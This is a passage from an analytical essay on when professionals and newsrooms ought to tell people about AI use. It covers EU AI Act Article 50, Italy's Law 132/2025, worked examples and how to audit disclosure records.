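Article 50(4) lets a newsroom publish AI drafts without a notice as long as someone checks them properly, so outlets have to make their own rules. Toff and Simon cite a study of 52 news organisations with published AI guidelines. Of these, 90% required some disclosure, but 82% didn't specify how or when.

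In 2023 the technology magazine Wired promised readers that it would mostly not use generative AI. According to Nieman Lab (2023), it did so because AI-written stories at the technology site CNET had been found to contain serious errors and plagiarised passages. Wired's editor, Gideon Lichfield, thought readers would appreciate the openness and the clear standards. Newsweek moved its policy in the opposite direction that year because it believed AI could help journalists work faster and more creatively. Nieman Lab (2024) describes an AI disclosure at Newsweek as one sign of a larger experiment.

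UVA Darden's *AI disclosure dilemma* contrasts outlets that require disclosure in certain cases with Business Insider, whose editor-in-chief told staff in a memo that they could use AI to draft stories, possibly without telling readers. According to the newsletter Status, which obtained the memo and is quoted by Talking Biz News, the editor wanted to encourage journalists to experiment and allowed them to use AI like any other tool for tasks such as research.

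There are good reasons for such a policy. An outlet is responsible for its stories whatever tools its reporters use. New York's courts saw no need for lawyers to disclose their use of AI on similar grounds. An AI label can reduce readers' trust in the outlet even when the story is sound. Labeling also puts honest outlets at a disadvantage, because a rival that uses just as much AI but doesn't disclose it will look more trustworthy.

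One reason to tell readers about AI use is that most of them ask to know. In *Disclose AI use (even if it hurts trust)*, Trusting News acknowledges that some people treat any use of AI as a red flag, and recommends that newsrooms also explain the tools, since disclosure alone may not build trust. Saying nothing is also risky, because Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls further when somebody else reveals the AI use. Joy Mayer, who founded the nonprofit Trusting News, says in The Journalist's Resource's *What U.S. audiences want newsrooms to disclose about their AI use* that much of the public already assumes journalists use AI.

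The comparison with other tools is convincing when reporters use AI for research, but much less so when they use it for drafting. Readers who see a reporter's name assume that she chose what to put first and what to leave out, and an AI draft makes some of those choices before she sees it. One line of disclosure can correct that impression with little loss of trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, only the detailed notices clearly lowered trust. If outlets agreed on the same rule, perhaps through a press council, the honest ones would no longer lose readers to rivals that don't disclose, though all of them might lose some trust.

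A newsroom's rule could depend on the AI's role and on the harm a mistake could do.

| What the AI did | A local football report | A story about a drug's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribed interviews | No notice | No notice; the reporter checks quotations against the recording |
| Drafted text that an editor checked | One line naming the editor | One line naming the editor and what she checked, plus the sources |
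| Chose which evidence the reporters saw | One line | An explanation of what the AI could have missed |
| Wrote text that nobody checked | A statement of that at the top | Don't publish it |

The bottom right cell is there because a label can't make up for missing review. Lin and Zhang also found in an experiment that an AI label made false health and food posts more believable, which is another reason not to rely on labels.

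### A routine weather summary

Every morning a regional news site publishes a weather paragraph for each of 40 towns. An AI model writes them from the national forecaster's figures. Checking each one for a minute would take an editor 243 hours a year, and on an ordinary day a mistake means that somebody gets wet. The site can reasonably leave the paragraphs unchecked if it tells readers:

> An AI model wrote this from the national forecaster's 5 a.m. figures, and no editor has checked it. See the official forecast for any warnings.

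The words "official forecast" would link to the forecaster's page. A single notice would then suit both people choosing a coat, who can ignore it, and sailors or farmers, who can follow the link to the detail they need.

A storm warning is a matter of public interest, since the European Commission uses one as an example, but it is doubtful whether "sunny spells, 18 degrees" is. If the site puts the notice on every paragraph, it doesn't have to make that decision 40 times a morning. Software could catch some errors by comparing the temperatures in the text with the forecaster's figures, but that wouldn't count as human review, so the site would still need the notice.

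When the forecaster issues a warning, much more is at stake, and the site should stop publishing unchecked paragraphs for the affected towns. An editor can check the area, times and severity against the official warning before each paragraph is published. Article 50(4) would then not require a label. A line such as "Tom Reyes checked this against the official warning at 5.40 a.m." would be more useful than a label, because warnings change during the day.

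### An investigation of leaked documents

A newspaper receives 400,000 leaked documents from a water company. At two minutes each, one reporter would need more than seven years to read them. An AI model picks out 3,000 that seem to be about sewage spills. Reporters read all 3,000, confirm what they can with other sources and write the story themselves.

Article 50(4) doesn't require a notice, because the AI didn't write any of the text, and Piasecki and colleagues would not ask for one either. The AI's part still matters for some of the claims, though not all. A reporter has read the email that supports "Managers knew about the March spill," so it doesn't matter how she found it. But "The company had 41 spills" is true only if the model didn't miss any, and reading the 3,000 documents can't show that.

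To test it, the reporters read 1,000 documents chosen at random from the 397,000 that the model rejected, and find nothing relevant. That sounds reassuring, but it establishes with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of the rejected documents are relevant. Up to 1,200 relevant documents could still be there. The story should therefore describe "at least 41 spills", with a notice under the byline:

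> We received 400,000 leaked documents, too many to read. An AI model picked out 3,000 that seemed to be about spills. Our reporters read all of those and wrote this story. The model may have missed some, so there may have been more than 41 spills. If you know of others, please write to Priya Nair.

In a similar example from the Press Council of South Africa's *Readers say they want journalists to disclose AI use*, the reporters explain that AI let them work faster and that they rechecked the public records by hand. The newspaper should avoid "with AI assistance" in the byline, because some readers would think AI wrote the accusations.

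The request for information is meant for the few readers who can check the story, such as the company's engineers. A separate methods page can give them and other specialists the model's name and version, the instructions the reporters gave it, the result of the random sample and the documents that are safe to publish. The paper should also state there whether it ran the model on its own computers or sent the files to an outside company, because anyone thinking of leaking documents to the paper will want to know who else might see them.

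## Setting a minimum that everyone is told

The newspaper chose how much to say about its document search, and the surgeon, the lawyers and the investment firm chose what to put in their letters. All of them had something to gain from saying less. Supporters of blanket disclosure want to remove that choice.

### The case for one rule

The professional who decides whether to disclose also bears the disclosure penalty. In the first lease example, the warning about clause 14 left the average tenant £472 better off. Suppose one tenant in 20 takes their next job to another firm after learning that AI wrote the summary, and each lost job would have brought in £800. The warning then costs the solicitor £40 per tenant. It also lets 12 tenants in every 1,000 catch a serious error. If one in ten of those errors would have led to a claim costing the firm £20,000, the warning saves £24 per tenant. The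 solicitor is therefore £16 better off per tenant by staying silent, while the average tenant is £472 worse off. Being found out reduces trust more than disclosing does, but a solicitor who expects nobody to find out will ignore that.

Recipients also can't contest a judgement they never see. A patient can dispute a doctor's finding that they are unable to make a decision. But a tenant who gets no warning because the solicitor assumed they were an expert has nothing to object to until something goes wrong.

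Even when people see the judgement, it can be insulting or unfair. A retired property lawyer may resent step-by-step instructions for finding a clause. If a firm tends to send those instructions to older clients or to people with foreign names, it is sorting clients by age and ethnicity, which may be unlawful. Giving everyone the same notice avoids singling people out.

Uniform rules are also easy to enforce. Suppose an inspector has 100 hours to cover 10,000 files. Looking for a required sentence takes five minutes a file, so the inspector can check 12% of them. Judging whether a calibrated notice suited its recipient takes half an hour, so the inspector can check only 2%. To outweigh the £16 saved by not disclosing, the fine for a missing notice would have to be about £133 under the uniform rule and £800 under the calibrated one.

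### What a calibrated policy can answer

A solicitor under a blanket rule still has the same incentive, but now it affects how the disclosure is worded. A firm that has to mention AI probably loses least by mentioning it vaguely, and an inspector who spends five minutes on a file will accept "AI may have been used". It works better if someone in the firm other than the author makes the specific warning the default for each type of document, so that leaving it out takes more effort than sending it.

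The firm can avoid hiding its judgements by publishing its disclosure categories and letting recipients see the reasons for the notice they got. The AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority about a breach of its disclosure rules, but people can't complain about one they don't suspect.

To avoid condescension and discrimination, the firm can ask every recipient the same question about the task and adjust only the wording and the amount of help based on its view of the reader. Giving everyone the same text would also disadvantage some people, since a notice written for the average reader is harder for those who read poorly or are reading in a second language. The firm should remove a warning only when it has evidence about the particular document, for example that the reader has the lease and has found the clause. In the Ralston Purina case, American judges likewise put the burden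 of proof on the company that wanted to tell its buyers less.

A uniform rule saves less on enforcement than it seems to. An inspector who finds no notice in a file can't tell whether AI was used in the work unless the firm keeps a log. If the firm has to keep one anyway, it can also record its reasons for each notice. If that cuts the inspector's time from half an hour to ten minutes, the necessary fine falls from £800 to about £267. The uniform rule is still cheaper to police, which is a good reason to keep a few duties uniform.

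Blanket rules also have problems. People stop reading notices they see everywhere, and a rule that covers any use of AI requires the same notice for a corrected comma as for a cancer diagnosis. If a firm uses AI on all 500 documents it sends a client in a year, and AI's part could affect the client's decisions in 20 of them, 96% of the notices are of no use to the client.

### Italy's near-blanket law

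Italy has come close to a blanket rule with Law 132/2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025), which took effect on 10 October 2025. Article 7, on health care, gives the person concerned the right to be informed about the use of AI technologies. It sets no threshold of importance and does not specify who must inform them, when, or in how much detail. A separate paragraph leaves every medical decision to doctors.

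In *Comunicazione n. 92* (2025), FNOMCeO, the national federation of doctors' professional bodies, sent Article 7 to provincial bodies with parliament's summary of it. Santangelo and colleagues read the article as requiring disclosure whenever AI is part of a patient's care. On ethical grounds, however, they would make disclosure proportionate to materiality and wouldn't require a signed form for every background algorithm. A hospital can satisfy both the legal reading and the ethical view by briefly telling every patient that it uses AI, then explaining the tools that affect their diagnosis or treatment.

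Article 13 covers the "intellectual professions", such as lawyers, accountants and engineers. They may use AI only for supporting tasks, and their own intellectual work must predominate. To protect clients' trust, they must also give them information about the AI systems they use, in "clear, simple and exhaustive" language. This duty would cover the lease summary, which Article 50 of the AI Act leaves out.

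Article 3 of the Italian law complicates this because it rules out new obligations for AI systems beyond those in the AI Act. The clause probably protects the companies that make AI, since Article 13 gives professionals a duty they didn't have before.

It is hard to be both simple and exhaustive, and Italian lawyers disagree about what "exhaustive" requires. Viola (2025), in *Modello di comunicazione di utilizzo della IA da parte dell'Avvocato*, gives a model notice listing every permitted use, from legal research to choosing a defence strategy. He thinks the list must be complete but need not name the tools, just as lawyers don't tell clients which journals they consulted. Ingrao and Marinelli, in *Intelligenza artificiale e diritto del lavoro*, take the article to mean that professionals must tell clients which systems they use. They also find the article very short for such an important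 subject, and worry that the law as a whole will lead to merely formal compliance.

Viola also thinks that a lawyer triggers the duty merely by looking at the AI-generated answer at the top of an ordinary Google search page. He adds that the article sets no deadline, so a lawyer can tell the client at any time before using the tool. If he is right about the search page, almost every Italian lawyer must give the notice, and clients learn very little from it.

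The professional bodies have responded with standard forms. In the national bar council's model, described in Santinon's (2026) *Policy, orientamenti, obiettivi dell'Avvocatura nella rivoluzione tecnologica della professione*, lawyers tell clients that they may use AI where useful and promise to verify the results carefully. The form lists secretarial work, legal research, first analysis of documents, drafts and summaries, but unlike Viola's list, this one is only illustrative. The same paragraph, given at the start of a case, covers uses as different as managing the lawyer's diary and drafting the client's defence.

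The accountants' national council did better, with a model clause that clients can act on. The clause, reproduced in Finanza e Fisco's *Uso dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, commits the accountant to giving details of the tools and security measures to clients who ask, and lets clients request that the accountant not use AI on their work.

These models show what professional bodies recommend, but they don't show what clients understand. Still, they suggest that when a duty covers every use of AI, the safest way to comply is a general clause that the client signs early and forgets. Viola's form ends with the client declaring that they have understood it, but asking them to explain it back would be a much better check. The law does guarantee that every client is told about AI at least once, which is a reasonable first layer for a fuller notice.

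Even this law's requirements vary with the recipient's age. Under Article 4, children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI technologies. Those aged 14 to 17 can consent to the use of their own personal data if the information about that use is easy to find and understand.

### A minimum that depends on the audience

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design AI systems so that people who deal with them directly know, by their first interaction, that they are dealing with a machine. A hospital or law firm that develops its own chatbot and puts it into service under its own name counts as a provider. The article doesn't cover an AI-drafted email that a doctor properly reviews and sends, but a firm can't escape the duty just because a person could have stepped in.

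The provider need not tell people if the AI would be obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" in the circumstances. The European Commission bases this standard on the "average consumer" of EU consumer law, and asks providers to apply it in two steps:

1. Work out who will probably use the system, including people it wasn't meant for.
2. Judge how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is.

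The exception applies only if such a person would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with AI, and the provider must be able to show this. Someone who knows that chatbots exist may not recognise one.

| System | Audience | Notice required? |
|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | Professional developers only | No |
| Tool that supports medical diagnosis | Trained health professionals only | No |
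| Internal assistant for legal or personnel questions | Trained staff who know it is AI | No |
| Helpdesk chatbot | General public | Yes |
| Robotic pet that looks and behaves like a real animal | General public | Yes |

The legal minimum therefore depends on the sophistication of the audience as a whole, not of each recipient. A software engineer who uses a bank's public chatbot must get the notice too, because the exception doesn't apply when children, older people, people with disabilities and people who know little about AI may use the same chatbot. In the refrigerant case, by contrast, a technician said he had misunderstood the danger, but his claim failed because the trade generally knew about it.

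The Commission's approach is stricter than the word "average" suggests, since the average customer might well recognise the bank's chatbot. It still seems right, because if 97% of 100,000 customers realise they are talking to a machine, 3,000 don't, and telling everyone takes one line. However, the EU's Court of Justice could read "average" more literally.

Vulnerable people are also entitled to a notice they can understand. Where children may use the system, the wording has to suit their age, and people with disabilities need an accessible format. The Commission recommends simpler wording for people with weak digital skills. One prominent notice is usually enough, but reminders are likely to be necessary where users are vulnerable or could easily be misled, as with health, financial or legal advice.

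The Commission wants notices to be "proportionate and calibrated" to the context and audience, partly to prevent "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring messages that appear everywhere. It says that a line in the terms and conditions isn't enough, and neither is calling the system an "assistant" or stating that "Services on this website use AI". In *New EU Guidelines For AI Labelling*, Friedman (2026) similarly complains that the sparkle icons on many AI products don't always show which content AI generated.

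The exception for professionals has a limit, because a radiologist may know that a tool is AI and still not notice when it is wrong. Santangelo and colleagues cite a study of breast X-rays in which the AI sometimes suggested the wrong category. When it did, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to below 20%, and even very experienced ones were right only 45.5% of the time. Doctors who already know they are using AI may therefore still need to be told what kind of mistake it makes.

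### Three duties to everyone, and the rest graded

A firm can combine the two approaches by adopting three duties that never depend on the recipient, and grading everything else.

1. Answer truthfully when anyone asks about AI.
2. Never imply that a person did what AI did.
3. Always tell people when they are talking to a machine.

Staff need a log of AI use to answer clients' questions truthfully, because a receptionist can't otherwise know how somebody else did the work. The receptionist can honestly say "I don't know, but I'll find out today", but not "our solicitors write all our summaries" if AI wrote the one in question. The duty to answer truthfully covers spelling correction too. Meeting it takes little work because only people who care will ask, but it can't replace a warning to a tenant who wouldn't think of asking.

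If the duty not to imply human work covered silence, the firm would have to disclose every AI draft, because a tenant who sees a solicitor's letterhead will probably assume that a solicitor wrote the summary. The policy would then become a blanket rule. It is more workable to apply the duty to what the firm says or does beyond using its letterhead. The statement "I have read your lease" must be true, a chatbot must not have a solicitor's name and photograph, and a bill must not charge for hours that nobody worked. The duty should also cover work that people value because a particular person did it, such as an apology or an expert's opinion. Whether the firm should correct an assumption that comes only from the letterhead depends on whether the assumption is material.

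Firms should tell everyone, including experts, when they are talking to a machine, although Article 50(1) sometimes allows an exception for experts. The notice takes a few seconds and saves the firm from having to prove that the person was obviously talking to a machine. On the phone, the machine should give the notice in its first sentence and repeat it whenever a human hands the caller back to it. An AI agent that books appointments or negotiates should also identify the person it acts for, as the European Commission asks.

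| The AI's part | What the firm does | What depends on the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and layout | Nothing unless someone asks | Nothing |
| A draft that a person has checked, with little at stake | Mentions it in its general terms | Nothing |
| Work that could change a decision or cause a serious loss | Sends a specific notice that names the reviewer and what they checked | The wording, the detail and the help with checking |
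| Judgement that replaces the professional's, or confidential papers going to an outside tool | Asks for consent first | How much the professional explains before asking |

Local law can add to this minimum. An Italian lawyer would list AI uses in the engagement letter and still send a specific notice when the AI's part could affect the client's decision. A Texas doctor would tell the patient about diagnostic AI even after reviewing its output. A lawyer filing papers under New York's Part 161 would not normally have to notify the court, but would still have to tell the client if the AI had influenced an important decision.

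### A record that someone else can check

Santangelo and colleagues recommend that when an AI system's output materially affects care, hospitals record the system and its version, the relevant input and output, and the clinician's interpretation. The aim is to record enough to reconstruct what happened, without documenting everything defensively. The same approach suits records of disclosure. For routine work, one entry can cover a whole type of document, but a firm needs a separate entry whenever it gives someone with a lot at stake less information than the standard notice does.

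Here is an entry for the copy of the lease summary that went to the company's lawyers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Work and recipient | Summary of the lease of 3 March, for the company's legal department |
| AI's part | [Model and version] wrote the draft |
| Human review | H. Marsh compared clauses 1 to 20 with the summary on 9 March. Nobody checked the references to the schedules |
| Worst likely error | A missing condition on leaving early, costing up to £50,000 |
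| What the recipient can check | On 10 March their lawyer, D. Okoro, confirmed that she had the lease, and named clause 14 when we asked how the company could leave early |
| Notice | Technical version, at the top of the summary, sent with the lease on 11 March |
| Left out, and why | The instruction to compare clause 14, because Ms Okoro had already found it |
| Questions about AI | None so far |
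| Decided by | H. Marsh, under the rule for leases that R. Lind set in January |
| Reopen if | The company passes the summary to its staff, or we change the model |

The line on what the solicitor left out matters most. If Ms Okoro later asks why she didn't get the instruction, the firm can show her the entry, and she can correct it if the conversation on 10 March went differently.

To audit the entries, a second solicitor can read 50 of them each quarter with the decision hidden, and decide independently whether each recipient should have received the specific warning. Suppose both solicitors would give it in 25 cases and neither would in 19. In five, only the second solicitor would give it, and in one, only the author did. They agree on 44 of the 50, or 88%, but two people who decided at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, allows for that:

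κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of cases on which they agreed, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance. The author gave the warning in 52% of cases and the second solicitor would have given it in 60%, so

*P*ₑ = 0.52 × 0.60 + 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.504

and κ = (0.88 − 0.504)/0.496 = 0.76. A value of 0 would mean no more agreement than chance, and 1 would mean complete agreement, so this is a fairly consistent policy. A much lower figure would suggest that the firm's categories are too vague and that what clients hear depends on which solicitor they get.

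The direction of the disagreements is also worth checking. In five of the six, the author had left out a warning that the second solicitor would have given. If disagreements were equally likely to go either way, five or more of the six would be omissions about 11% of the time, so one quarter is weak evidence of a tendency. If the pattern continued for a year, giving 20 out of 24, the probability would be below one in 1,000. The firm would then have good evidence that its authors tend to leave out warnings their colleagues would give, and should let them omit the warning only with a colleague's agreement.

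The auditor should also read the firm's reasons for not sending the standard warning. "Found clause 14 when asked" describes something the recipient did, but "Client is a surgeon" describes only who the client is, so the firm should send that client the warning.
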